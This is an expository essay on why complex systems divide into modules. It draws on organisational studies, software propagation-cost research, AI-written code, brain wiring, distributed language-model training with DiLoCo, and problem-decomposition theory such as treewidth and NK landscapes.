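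A misjudged division can be much more expensive than that. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) quotes a press account of Intel's Itanium processor, on which as many as 500 people worked. Separate groups designed the pieces without knowing exactly how they would fit together. When a project leader first assembled the modules on a floor plan in 1996, the chip was far too large to manufacture economically, and Intel eventually had to adopt a new manufacturing process to shrink it. When the engineers then began to speed up slow signals, they found that a small change in one module could force several hundred people to revise their work on others.

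Ethiraj and Levinthal used a simulation to test whether it is worse to divide a system into too many modules or too few. Their simulated product consists of 30 yes-or-no decisions in five nearly independent groups. The designers may divide the decisions into anything from one module to 30. In each period, every module tries a change and keeps it if the module's own performance improves, ignoring any effect on the others.

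After 100 periods, designers who had found the five true groups reached an average performance of 0.680. Designers who put everything in a single module reached 0.663, because they could try only one change at a time. Those who used 30 modules got stuck in a cycle between 0.565 and 0.575, because each module's improvements kept disrupting the others. Designs with three or six modules did about as well as those with five, so small mistakes did little harm. The single-module design also kept improving slowly, and by period 1,000 it had reached 0.685, slightly above the level at which the five-module design had settled. In this model, the right division helps designers reach a good product sooner but does not improve the final result.

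The simulation favors integration in one respect, because it lets the designers of a single module see without any effort how each change affects the whole product. Human designers of a processor can't do that, but an AI with an accurate simulator might come much closer.

### Products that resemble their makers

In 1968 the computer scientist Melvin Conway predicted that an organisation tends to produce designs that copy its own communication structure, which researchers now call the mirroring hypothesis. If he is right, the boundaries between modules depend partly on the organisation and not only on the problem, so different organisations working on the same problem should arrive at different designs.

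MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the Duality Between Product and Organizational Architectures*, tested it on software. They compared open-source programs, written by scattered volunteers, with programs of the same type by small, close-knit teams, mostly in commercial firms. Their measure was propagation cost, the average share of a program's files that a change in one file could affect. To calculate it, let $M$ be a matrix with a 1 wherever one file depends directly on another. The powers of $M$ show the indirect dependencies, so the sum

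$$V=\sum_{n\ge 0}M^n$$

has an entry above zero wherever a chain of any length connects two files, and the propagation cost is the share of such entries. In their small example, six files have only five direct dependencies between them, but 15 of the 36 entries in $V$ are above zero (each file counts as depending on itself), for a propagation cost of 42%.

| Type of program | Propagation cost, open source | Propagation cost, close-knit team |
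|---|---|---|
| Financial management | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

The open-source program was more modular in every pair. Gnumeric, the spreadsheet with the unusually high figure, was an exception among the open-source programs, but it still fits the hypothesis because a few people did most of the work on it. One of them made almost 40% of the changes.

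The direction of cause and effect is less clear. Volunteers can contribute more easily to a program if they don't have to understand all of it, so a modular program may attract a scattered community instead of resulting from one. MacCormack and colleagues suggest that Gnumeric's tangled design may have driven contributors away. The sample is also small, and firms rarely release their source code, so for some commercial products the researchers had to use the first version released as open source.

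Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The Mirroring Hypothesis*, reviewed 142 studies, many of which examined whether people who work on interdependent parts also have organisational ties, such as regular communication or a common employer. Of the descriptive studies of firms and industries, 70% strongly supported the hypothesis that they do, 22% partly supported it and 8% did not support it. Among descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, most of which produced software, 56% did not support it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the paired comparison, because open-source programs can be more modular than commercial ones even if the volunteers who work on connected parts have no special ties to one another. Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools let such people coordinate in other ways.

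Mirroring is common but not necessarily ideal. In the photolithography industry, whose equipment prints circuits onto chips, the market leader lost its position each time a new generation of machines connected the components differently. The usual explanation, according to MacCormack and colleagues, is that the leading firms had organised themselves around the old connections. Colfer and Baldwin therefore recommend that firms in fast-changing industries understand more parts than they make. On this view, firms can benefit from dividing the work while keeping the information barriers low.

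When a design is stable, firms risk less by sharing little information with suppliers. *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis* examined 100 components from three makers of air conditioners. The firms shared less information with the suppliers of loosely coupled components, as long as the architecture around those components stayed the same.

### A designer that can read the whole codebase

Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to save scarce cognitive resources, and note that systems don't need it when they are simple enough for people to understand as a whole. A program that is too complex for a human team to understand this way might be simple for an AI that can read all of it. The worst cases in Parnas's table would also take less work for such an AI, since it could rewrite five modules almost as easily as one.

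Miller and Drexler predicted that AI would at first make local boundaries more important, because early automated programmers would have so little ability to plan and comprehend. This prediction stops applying as the programmers improve.

Some reasons for modules would remain even if designers understood the code perfectly. Being able to replace a part is valuable because nobody knows beforehand which new version will work best, and reading the existing code won't settle it. Much of the dispersed knowledge Hayek wrote about, such as what users want and what they would give up for it, isn't in the code either.

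A recent project suggests that sweeping changes now take much less work than they used to. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner, who works for Bun's owner, Anthropic, used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Willison (2026) remarks on his blog that the port took Sumner significantly less time than the two months he had spent promising to write about it. Information hiding could not have confined this change to one module, because the change replaced the language in which all the modules were written. If a team can make such a change in less than two months, it has less reason to spend effort in advance on boundaries that would confine smaller changes.

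The port doesn't show how an AI would divide a system if it could choose. In a note reposted by bubbles.town, Sumner said that the new version kept "the same architecture, the same data structures." In a post from May, Sumner (2026) said that the Rust version was split into many dozens of crates, the units in which Rust compiles code. He gave faster compilation as the reason for the split, not ease of understanding. But crates can't depend on one another in a circle, which made it tricky to arrange the program in layers.

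Human supervisors still can't take in the whole of a large program, even if an AI can. Sumner had an existing test suite to check the new version against, and Willison singles out the trial runs and adversarial reviews in his account of the project. Such checks treat a program partly as a closed box with known behaviour. Supervisors may therefore want clear interfaces long after the AI that writes the code has stopped needing them.

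Measurements of AI-written code don't yet show whether AI tends to build more or less modular systems than people do. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found that code from three language models was generally simpler and more repetitive than human code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports that AI-written functions in Python, Java and C have roughly half as many lines as human ones and about half the cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through the code. Neither result is about the connections between modules, and short, simple functions can still all depend on one another. Repetition is a bad sign if it means that the same design decision appears in many places, because anyone who changes it has to find every copy.

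*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) comes closer to what Parnas cared about, which is how easily somebody can change a program later. It compares human and agent solutions to the same programming task by having an agent make a further change to each. The agents did worse overall when they built on agent-written code, and in some cases they failed even though both original solutions had passed their tests. So the quality of existing code still matters to an AI that has to modify it. The experiment doesn't establish that poor modularity caused the difference, though, since code can be hard to extend for many other reasons.

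The answer may also differ between AI systems. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined changes that five coding agents had submitted to real projects, and the agents differed more from one another than from human programmers on several measures of quality and maintenance. Long-term evidence is even scarcer, and *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes the effects of AI-written code on maintenance over successive releases as poorly understood.

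A better test would have agents build the same large program from scratch many times, sometimes alone and sometimes in groups with separate contexts, and compare the propagation costs of the results. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The mirroring hypothesis predicts that a single agent with everything in one context should write programs whose parts depend more on each other, because it resembles a very close-knit team. If the single agent's programs were just as modular as the groups', that would be evidence against limited knowledge as the explanation for modularity, unless the agent had learned to write modular code from the human code in its training data.

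## The cost of moving information

An AI that can read a whole codebase has less need of the barriers that Parnas's programmers relied on. But its parts still have to exchange information, which takes wires, energy and time. These requirements alone might divide a large system, even if nobody wanted it divided.

A system of $n$ parts has $n(n-1)/2$ possible links between pairs, or 45 for 10 parts and 499,500 for 1,000. Suppose the 1,000 parts are divided into 100 groups of ten, with all the parts in each group linked to each other and a single link between each pair of groups. This takes 4,500 links within groups and 4,950 between them, about 2% of the full number. But each link between two groups replaces 100 possible links between their members, so it will become congested unless the groups exchange little information.

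A central exchange would need even fewer links, one for each part, but traffic would still be a problem. If each of the 1,000 parts sends a message to every other part, the exchange has to pass on 999,000 messages, and each part has to read 999. So the square in the formula matters more as a measure of how much the parts would have to send and read to keep one another informed than as a count of links.

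### Signal delay

Light covers 30 cm in a nanosecond, which is one cycle of a processor running at 1 GHz. A signal therefore takes at least 33 million cycles to travel 10,000 km, and a round trip takes at least 67 million. Optical fibre carries light at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so real links are slower.

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, examined what such delays would mean for very large minds. He compares the time a signal needs to cross a system with the time the system needs for one step of its own work:

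$$S=\frac{\text{length}}{\text{signal speed}\times\text{time per step}}.$$

When $S$ is far below 1, distant information arrives almost at once. When $S$ is far above 1, a part goes through many steps before that information arrives.

| System | Length | Time per step | Distance a signal covers in one step | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10 cm | 1 millisecond | 10 cm | 1 |
| Two 1 GHz processors far apart | 10,000 km | 1 nanosecond | 30 cm | 33 million |
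| "Zeus", Sandberg's planet-sized computer | 12,000 km | 1 picosecond | 0.3 mm | 40 billion |

The figure for the brain is rough. A later post on the same subject, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives delays from a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds and a maximum firing rate of about 100 per second, which would put the ratio anywhere from well below 1 to about 10.

Faster processors raise $S$ because they complete more steps in the time a signal takes to travel a given distance. They can therefore worsen barriers that come from slow communication.

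Zeus is an imaginary sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km. Its processing nodes are each about 0.3 mm wide, the distance light covers in one step. Each node has about 100 links, and only one of them goes to a remote node, yet these long links take up some 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. The nodes form a layer 1,350 metres thick around a ball of cable. Sandberg also expects communication to produce much of the machine's heat.

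The cable dominates because its volume grows faster with the radius $r$ than the number of nodes does. If the nodes keep the same size and spacing, their number grows as $r^3$. If each node also keeps a single long link, whose length grows as $r$, the total volume of cable grows as $r^4$. As such a machine gets larger, either cable fills a growing share of its volume or each node has fewer long links. Linking every node to every other would take far more cable, since the number of links alone would grow as $r^6$.

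Sandberg proposes modularisation as a remedy for delay. He points out that people can react quickly, although the brain as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds, because fast local systems do most of the processing and slower systems regulate them. He conjectures that with more levels of this kind, a much larger mind could remain a single mind.

By his figures, a human-like mind running at normal speed could be 30,000 km across, more than twice the diameter of the Earth, before the speed of light limited it. The argument from delay applies to systems that are large for their speed. It would apply to every sufficiently capable system only if that capability required so much hardware, running so fast, that no compact machine would suffice.

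### Wiring in brains

Wiring has taken up space and energy in brains throughout their evolution, so brains should show how these demands shape a system. The grey matter of the cortex contains its cell bodies, and the white matter consists of the long fibres that connect distant areas. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000) report in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter* that white matter increases by a larger factor than grey matter from smaller to larger species. They explain that a larger brain needs longer fibres to connect distant areas, and the same reason applies to the cable in Zeus.

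*Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) used scans of 201 animals, with brains from under 0.1 to almost 1,600 cubic centimetres. White matter volume grew as grey matter volume to the power of 1.16, so ten times as much grey matter went with about 14 times as much white matter. The paper describes this exponent as close to the 4/3 in earlier work, which overstates the match, since 4/3 would mean about 22 times as much white matter. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* found growth in the same direction across 14 primate species.

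Researchers disagree about whether white matter scales by a single law in all mammals. Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, conclude that it does not and that brains do not minimise their wiring. They attribute the ratio of white to grey matter to the way the cortex folds. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* compared rodents with primates and found separate curves for the two groups. It estimates that a cortex with ten times as many neurons takes up about 45 times as much space in rodents but about 9 times as much in primates.

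Even without this dispute, the growth of white matter would be weak evidence for modules. It means that large brains devote more tissue to long connections, whereas a brain divided into nearly separate parts could presumably have devoted less.

The layout of the connections is more informative. Puxeddu and colleagues found that larger brains have denser, more compact modules, and that their longest fibres are more likely to run between modules than within one. These trends are moderate: brain volume has a rank correlation of 0.47 with the density of connections within modules and 0.35 with the use of long fibres between them. The method searches for the clearest division into modules, so it will find modules in almost any network, but the trends disappeared when the researchers shuffled the assignment of regions to modules.

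### From delay to specialised hemispheres

These findings describe which parts are connected, not what each part does. In *Time is of the essence* (1994), Ringo and colleagues proposed how slow connections could lead to specialisation. Most of the fibres in the corpus callosum, the main bridge between the two halves of the human brain, are less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. An average insulated fibre between the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, would take more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal across. A single crossing might be tolerable, but a computation that needed repeated exchanges between the two sides would be very slow. They therefore expected the machinery for each urgent and finely detailed task to gather in one hemisphere. Tasks that use overlapping machinery would then end up on the same side, and the two hemispheres would come to specialise. They predicted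 strong specialisation in elephants and whales, whose brains are larger than ours.

Thicker fibres conduct faster but take up more space. According to *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, most callosal fibres are about as thick in large species as in small ones, and large brains add only a small number of thick fibres. Most signals therefore take longer to cross between the hemispheres in larger brains.

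A brain could also avoid the delay by keeping a full set of machinery in each hemisphere. Ringo's conjecture seems to also require that duplicating this much brain tissue would take too many resources.

The evidence that larger brains are more sparsely connected is better than the evidence that they are more specialised. In *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues found that larger human brains have a greater share of their connections within hemispheres rather than between them, in both men and women. They take this to confirm Ringo's conjecture, but they measured connectivity, not specialisation. Puxeddu and colleagues also found fewer connections between hemispheres in larger brains across mammals, though regions on opposite sides were just as likely to belong to the same module.

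Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023), in *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, tested the prediction about specialisation by comparing preferences for the left or right limb across 28 species. If delay drives specialisation, species with larger brains should have fewer individuals without a preferred side. They found no such relationship. Species with larger brains did have more right-sided and fewer left-sided animals, which confirmed two of the six preregistered hypotheses but isn't what Ringo's conjecture mainly predicts. They suggest that social species' need to coordinate with one another may matter too. Limb preference is a crude measure of how a brain is organised, and primates were overrepresented in the sample, so the conjecture may survive a better test.

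### Evolving networks that pay for their connections

Researchers can't rerun the evolution of the brain without a penalty for wiring, but they can simulate evolution with and without one. In Clune and colleagues' simulations, a fairly mild penalty made retina networks more modular. The penalty was the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections, and it affected selection only 25% of the time, while performance always did.

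When Clune and colleagues penalized networks for their connections, 56% of the runs produced networks that kept the left and right inputs in separate modules, compared with none of the runs without the penalty. Performance also improved, with the median run ending in a network that classified every pattern correctly, up from 98% of patterns without the penalty. They suggest this is because smaller networks have fewer values to tune. They don't dispute the common view that the best possible integrated design usually outperforms the best possible modular one, but evolution may never find that integrated design.

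Modular networks also adapted much faster. When the goal changed from "left *and* right" to "left *or* right", networks that had evolved with the charge typically needed 3 generations to relearn the task, and those that had evolved without it needed 65. For the reverse change, the figures were 12 and about 220.

The layout of the retina, where the pixels of each half lie next to each other, doesn't seem to explain the effect, since modularity rose by about as much when the researchers scattered the inputs at random. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length also gave similar results. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that penalizing connections also makes networks hierarchical. Without the penalty, networks didn't become hierarchical even when their task was hierarchical.

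Clune and colleagues also had networks report whether any four pixels of the retina were on, a task that doesn't divide because the answer depends on every pixel. Penalizing connections still increased modularity, though to a lower level than on the divisible task. Among networks the researchers generated at random, without regard to performance, those with low connection penalties also tended to be modular. A penalty on connections can therefore produce modules that correspond to nothing in the problem, so modules in a brain don't prove that the brain's tasks divide in the same way.

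These networks were tiny, and the experimenters set the penalty for each connection. Salatiello cites several studies in which larger artificial networks also became modular when their designers favoured short connections. Ordinary training does not penalise distance between units, which usually have no position in space, so this pressure is absent unless somebody adds it.

### Keeping distant copies consistent

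Computer systems often avoid long waits by storing a copy of the data wherever somebody needs it, but keeping the copies consistent takes extra work.

Suppose a bank keeps your balance in two data centres 10,000 km apart. If each withdrawal has to wait for the other centre to confirm it, the signal's round trip alone takes 67 milliseconds, so the bank can process at most 15 successive withdrawals a second from your account. If the connection fails, each centre must either refuse withdrawals or risk letting you take out the same money twice. This is an example of the CAP theorem, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. During a partition, when a failure cuts one part of the network off from another, a system can't guarantee both that all copies agree and that all of them keep answering.

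To stay available, each side must work for a while without the latest information from elsewhere. The barrier between them holds back only recent changes, as it does between identical copies of one model, and neither side becomes specialised.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, applies the same trade-off between consistency and availability to the training of language models. The usual method puts consistency first. Each group of chips works on different examples, and all the groups combine their corrections to the weights after every step, so every chip works from the same version of the model. Google's *We terminated a TPU mid-training and it recovered in seconds* explains that if one machine disappears, the others wait for data that will never arrive, until the program stops and everything has to restart from the last saved version.

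### Training with less communication

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, relaxes the demand for consistency. Each of $M$ groups of chips, or workers, has its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. It trains alone for $H$ steps, and then all the workers compare how far their weights have moved. If $\theta$ stands for the weights at the last synchronisation and $\theta_m$ for those that worker $m$ has reached since, the average change is

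$$\Delta=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta-\theta_m\right).$$

DiLoCo applies $\Delta$ to $\theta$ as a correction with momentum, which carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds. This gives a much better model than subtracting $\Delta$ alone, which would just average the workers' weights. Every worker then continues from the updated $\theta$. The workers communicate once every $H$ steps instead of every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of $H$.

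A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and synchronises them at different times, so the connection never has to carry the whole model at once. Workers can keep training while a fragment is in transit. But they must still synchronise each fragment together, so a slow or broken worker can hold up the others.

Decoupled DiLoCo removes this dependence too. A central program collects each fragment from whichever workers are ready, as long as there are enough of them. It may wait for slower workers if there is time. It then gives more weight to workers that have processed more data and sends out the updated fragment. A stalled worker receives the missed updates when it resumes.

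The Google team simulated chip failures to see how much computing time this would save. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 2.4 million chips would have a failure about every 13 seconds.

| Arrangement | Useful share of computing time, 150,000 chips | Useful share of computing time, 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, no way to continue without failed chips | 72% | 18% |
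| One worker that can shrink and carry on | 88% | 40% |
| 4 decoupled workers | 96% | 73% |
| 16 decoupled workers | 99% | 86% |

The table comes from a model of failures, and the team's physical experiments used thousands of chips, not millions. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports in *구글, 학습·추론 모두 효율로 승부* that Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. At two bytes per parameter, sending one copy of the model over those links takes between 38 and 96 seconds, so exchanging updates of that size after every step would leave the chips idle most of the time.

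Less frequent communication can make a model worse. If one worker raises a weight by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the average change is zero, even if each change reduced the error when combined with that worker's other changes. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) says that DiLoCo reduces communication but combines the workers' results less well. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) also loosens the requirement that the workers' copies of the model match, letting them agree only approximately. This keeps the chips much busier, and the models learn about as well as with DiLoCo or slightly worse, but training becomes less stable as the copies drift apart.

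So far the loss in quality seems small. The Google team found that models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo performed comparably to conventionally trained ones on text and image tasks. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* also notes that DiLoCo can match or beat conventional training with the same amount of computation. If parts of a system can work alone for long stretches with so little loss, constant communication between them must have been partly redundant.

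### Thin channels between identical parts

A DiLoCo worker is a module by the interaction test, since its chips exchange far more information with one another than with those of other workers. It also has an information barrier, because other workers can't access what it has learned since the last synchronisation. But the workers don't specialise. They all hold the whole model and pursue the same objective, and each synchronisation removes the differences that have built up between them. Together they produce an ordinary language model, which can run in one place and retains no trace of the division between workers.

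If moving information takes a lot of time or energy, the parts of a system should therefore exchange little of it, but they could still be identical. There is reason to expect them to differ only if copying information also takes substantial resources. In a brain it probably does, because a second set of neurons needs space and energy. A computer can easily copy a model if it has room for it. When a system is too large for any one site, each site has to hold something different, and it makes sense to keep material that is often used together in the same place. This would produce specialised modules, though only to the extent that some pieces of information are rarely used together.

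Builders can also spend money on better networks to keep a large system connected. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, from November 2026, describes AI clusters that have outgrown single data centres because one site can't supply enough power, cooling or space. Google intends its Virgo network to make a campus of data centres work as one system, while Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, switching chips and optical equipment to join clusters in different regions. Companies probably wouldn't spend money on this if loosely connected clusters worked equally well for everything. But Google is also developing Decoupled DiLoCo, so it evidently doesn't think tight integration is always necessary.

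Neither approach removes the underlying pressure. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed of AI chips is rising faster than the capacity to communicate between them, so the chips could do more and more computation in the time each exchange takes. Like the overhead of trading in Miller and Drexler's markets, this favours keeping frequent exchanges inside larger units. The size of those units depends on the hardware, and a fast network can make a whole building behave like a single unit.

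When information takes little time or energy to send, the difficulty of moving it is also no reason to withhold it. Two language-model agents in the same data centre can exchange their entire histories in a fraction of a second, so if they pass on only a short summary, transmission limits are unlikely to be the reason.

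## Whether hard problems come apart into loosely linked pieces

If two agents could easily exchange everything they know but send each other only short summaries, the summaries may be all they need. Drexler thinks many large tasks are like this. One of his examples is a company that develops and operates a chemical-processing plant. The company needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, financial management and customer relations. He sees little benefit in merging the daily work in these fields, even for a system without human limits on memory and communication. Whoever coordinates the four fields needs only a small part of what the specialists know.

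Drexler makes the same point about learning. People can train in these subjects in parallel because someone can learn most of organic chemistry without knowing any accounting. He thinks knowledge and information flow cluster because of the tasks themselves. If he is right, better designers and faster networks wouldn't remove this reason for modules. He also concludes that handing the whole job to a single opaque system would only "reproduce the task structure inside the box while making its organization opaque."

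Much of Drexler's evidence comes from human organisations, which would have had to divide the work anyway because nobody can learn all of it. The links between fields are also stronger at some times than at others. A chemist's choice of solvent can affect which steel the engineers need for the pipes, what the insurance costs and which customers will buy the product. These questions are all open at once while a plant is being designed. By the time it is running, they have been settled, and the departments can mostly work separately. Drexler is talking about day-to-day work, where his claim is most plausible.

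### A safe with ten dials

Simon's example of a faulty safe shows how much less searching a problem can take when its parts can be solved separately. The lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, which makes $100^{10}$ combinations. Someone trying them blindly will need to test about half of them on average, or fifty billion billion. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the dials can be set one at a time, with an average of 50 tries each and 500 in total. Simon warns that the example may exaggerate the reduction because it assumes that all combinations are equally likely.

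A safe that works properly has the same ten dials, and their correct settings are just as independent of each other. The only difference is that a burglar gets no feedback on individual dials. So a problem can consist of completely separate pieces and still be impossible to solve one piece at a time.

One burglar who works through the safe's ten dials in order, listening for each click, needs 500 tries. Ten burglars with a dial each also need 500 tries in total, but they finish after about 91 rounds because they work at the same time. None of them has to hear another's click, so a barrier between them would do no harm, but it wouldn't help them open the safe. An integrated system can take advantage of separate pieces as well as a divided one can, apart from the time saved by working in parallel.

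### Thirty linked decisions

The pieces of a real problem usually affect one another. Suppose a design consists of 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row, $x_1$ to $x_{30}$, and each one interacts only with its neighbours. The total cost is

$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{29}c_i(x_i,x_{i+1}).$$

There are $2^{30}$ possible designs, or about a billion, but we don't have to check them all. Let $m_i(x_i)$ be the lowest possible cost of the chain up to decision $i$, for a given choice of $x_i$. Starting from $m_1=0$, we can work along the chain:

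$$m_{i+1}(x_{i+1})=\min_{x_i}\left[m_i(x_i)+c_i(x_i,x_{i+1})\right].$$

The calculation checks four combinations for each of the 29 links, so it takes 116 steps. Tracing the choices backwards then gives the best design.

Computer scientists use a measure called treewidth to describe how far this method extends to other patterns of links. Put the variables into overlapping groups and arrange the groups in a tree. Every linked pair must appear together in at least one group, and the groups that contain any given variable must be connected to one another in the tree. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth $w$ is the smallest width that any arrangement achieves. For $n$ yes-or-no variables, finding the best combination takes at most about

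$$n\times 2^{\,w+1}$$

steps. In the chain, each group is a pair of neighbours, so $w=1$ and the formula gives 120.

| Links among the 30 variables | Treewidth | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 120 |
| Ring | 2 | 240 |
| Grid, 5 by 6 | 5 | 1,920 |
| Every variable linked to every other | 29 | 1 billion (one group, which we have to search in full) |

Treewidth also determines how narrow the interface between two parts of a problem can be without losing the best solution. Decision 15 cuts the chain in two. However complicated the left half is, the right half needs only two numbers from it: its lowest cost if decision 15 is yes, and its lowest cost if decision 15 is no. More tightly linked problems need longer messages, up to about $2^w$ numbers for treewidth $w$.

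Each half has to report its cost for both yes and no. Suppose the left half costs 10 with yes and 11 with no, while the right half costs 20 with yes and 5 with no. If the left half reports only its cheaper option, yes, the whole design costs 30, though choosing no would bring it down to 16. An engine component can cause the same kind of loss if it returns a single engine, and it largely avoids the loss if it returns the cheapest engine at each of several weights. Some of the harm that people attribute to dividing a problem may therefore come from interfaces that pass along one answer instead of a table of options and their costs.

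### Functions built from small functions

A similar advantage appears in the theory of neural networks. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, asked how large a network has to be to approximate a function of $n$ variables with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Let $m$ be the number of continuous derivatives that the function has, which is a measure of its smoothness. If smoothness is all we know about the function, a shallow network, which has a single layer between input and output, needs on the order of

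$$N_{\text{shallow}}=O\!\left(\varepsilon^{-n/m}\right)$$

units, and no other reasonable method can do better for all such functions. Now suppose that the function consists of functions of two variables arranged in a tree. With four variables, for example, it could be

$$u=g_1(x_1,x_2),\qquad v=g_2(x_3,x_4),\qquad f=g_3(u,v).$$

A deep network with the same structure then needs only

$$N_{\text{deep}}=O\!\left((n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}\right)$$

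units. With eight variables, $m=1$ and an error of 0.1, the formulas give 100 million units for the shallow network and 700 for the deep one, leaving aside constant factors. The number of variables has moved out of the exponent.

The second formula assumes that each small function is smooth, which keeps errors from growing out of control as they move up the tree. It also assumes that each unit's response to its input is smooth and not a polynomial, although Poggio and colleagues derive a similar result for a common type of unit whose response has a sharp corner. The network may have more connections than the function needs, as long as it contains the function's tree. Both formulas concern whether a good network exists, not whether training will find it.

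Poggio and colleagues also trained networks to classify small photographs. Networks in which each unit took input from only a small patch of the layer below did much better than fully connected ones, even when units at different positions didn't share weights. This suggests that networks whose steps have few inputs do better on at least some real tasks.

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is "compositionally sparse," meaning that it consists of a manageable number of small functions, each with no more than a fixed number of inputs. Poggio (2025) gives a short version of the argument in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*. An idealised computer reads and changes only a few symbols at each step, so if we write out the whole calculation as a circuit, every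 element needs at most about three inputs.

This doesn't prove Drexler's premise, because small steps needn't form clusters. In a large random network where each element has only three links, the treewidth typically grows in proportion to the size of the network, so dividing it in half requires cutting a great many links. The theorem covers every program that runs in a reasonable time, including tangled ones. It excludes most conceivable functions, which have no usable structure (by the no-free-lunch theorem, no search method beats any other when averaged over all conceivable functions). But excluding them doesn't show whether the remaining functions have narrow places where one could put an interface.

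Physics offers a better reason to expect clusters. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) mentions that natural functions may be compositionally sparse because physical processes involve local interactions at a series of scales. Simon's building, with its rooms and cubicles, is nearly decomposable for a similar reason. This explanation suits pipes and reactors, but it is less convincing for law or mathematics, where a result in one area can matter in another, however distant it seems.

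### Rugged landscapes

Another of Stuart Kauffman's models, the NK model, shows how strong links between parts affect a search that proceeds by small improvements. A system has $N$ parts, each in one of two states. Each part's contribution to performance depends on its own state and the states of $K$ other parts, and the model sets it to a random number between 0 and 1 for each combination of those states. Overall performance is the average of the contributions. A searcher changes one part at a time and keeps the change if performance improves.

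When $K=0$, each part has a better state regardless of the others, and any series of improvements ends at the best design. When $K=N-1$, a single change redraws every contribution, so similar designs have unrelated scores. A design is then a local peak if it happens to beat its $N$ neighbours, which has a probability of $1/(N+1)$. The expected number of peaks is

$$\frac{2^N}{N+1},$$

or about 35 million for 30 parts. A typical peak scores about 0.61, not far above the 0.50 of an average design, and the searcher gets stuck on the first one it reaches.

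However, $K$ gives the number of dependencies but not their arrangement. If 30 parts are in a row and each depends on the next two, the landscape can have many peaks, but the treewidth is only 2, and the method for the chain finds the highest peak in about 240 steps. Placing the same number of dependencies at random usually makes the treewidth much larger. A rugged landscape is therefore mainly a problem for search methods that ignore how the parts are linked.

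Dividing the parts among several searchers creates another problem, because each may adjust to a version of the other parts that has already changed. This caused the cycling in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation when designers used far too many modules. Suppose one team designs a round plug and another a square socket, and each sees only the other's design from last week. Each team changes its part to match, so the plug becomes square and the socket becomes round. This can repeat forever, although either change alone would have made the parts fit.

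Having too few modules is less harmful than having too many. Ethiraj and Levinthal write that it leads designers to search only modestly and risk settling too early on an inferior design, like one of Kauffman's lower peaks. Designers who don't know where the boundaries belong should therefore probably start with a few large modules, provided they can judge the effects of changes inside them.

### Problems that give no partial credit

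The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or an even number of ones. The problem of finding it is easy to divide, even though changing any bit reverses the answer. For a 30-bit string, one person can count the ones in the first 15 bits and another those in the last 15, and each needs to report only "odd" or "even".

The problem is different when a learner has to work out from random examples which of 30 bits count towards the parity. There are about a billion possible sets, and a guess that is wrong about only one bit predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so the learner can't tell that it is close. But each example is an equation in 30 unknowns, and the learner can usually find the set by solving a few more than 30 of these equations together. This method uses all the bits at once, and it fails if some of the answers in the examples are wrong.

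Danhofer and colleagues cite a harder case from cryptography, a 1986 result that assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, no efficient method can learn certain circuits of moderate size from examples of their inputs and outputs. These circuits are compositionally sparse like any others, so a task can consist entirely of small, simple steps and still be impossible to learn efficiently from examples.

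Cipher designers try to make sure that a nearly correct key works no better than a completely wrong one. Programmers likewise avoid password checks that stop at the first wrong character, because the delay before the reply would reveal how many characters were right. The need for these precautions suggests that many systems leak partial clues unless somebody prevents it. But ordinary problems can also lack such clues. For example, a new business may fail for any of a dozen reasons without its founders knowing which.

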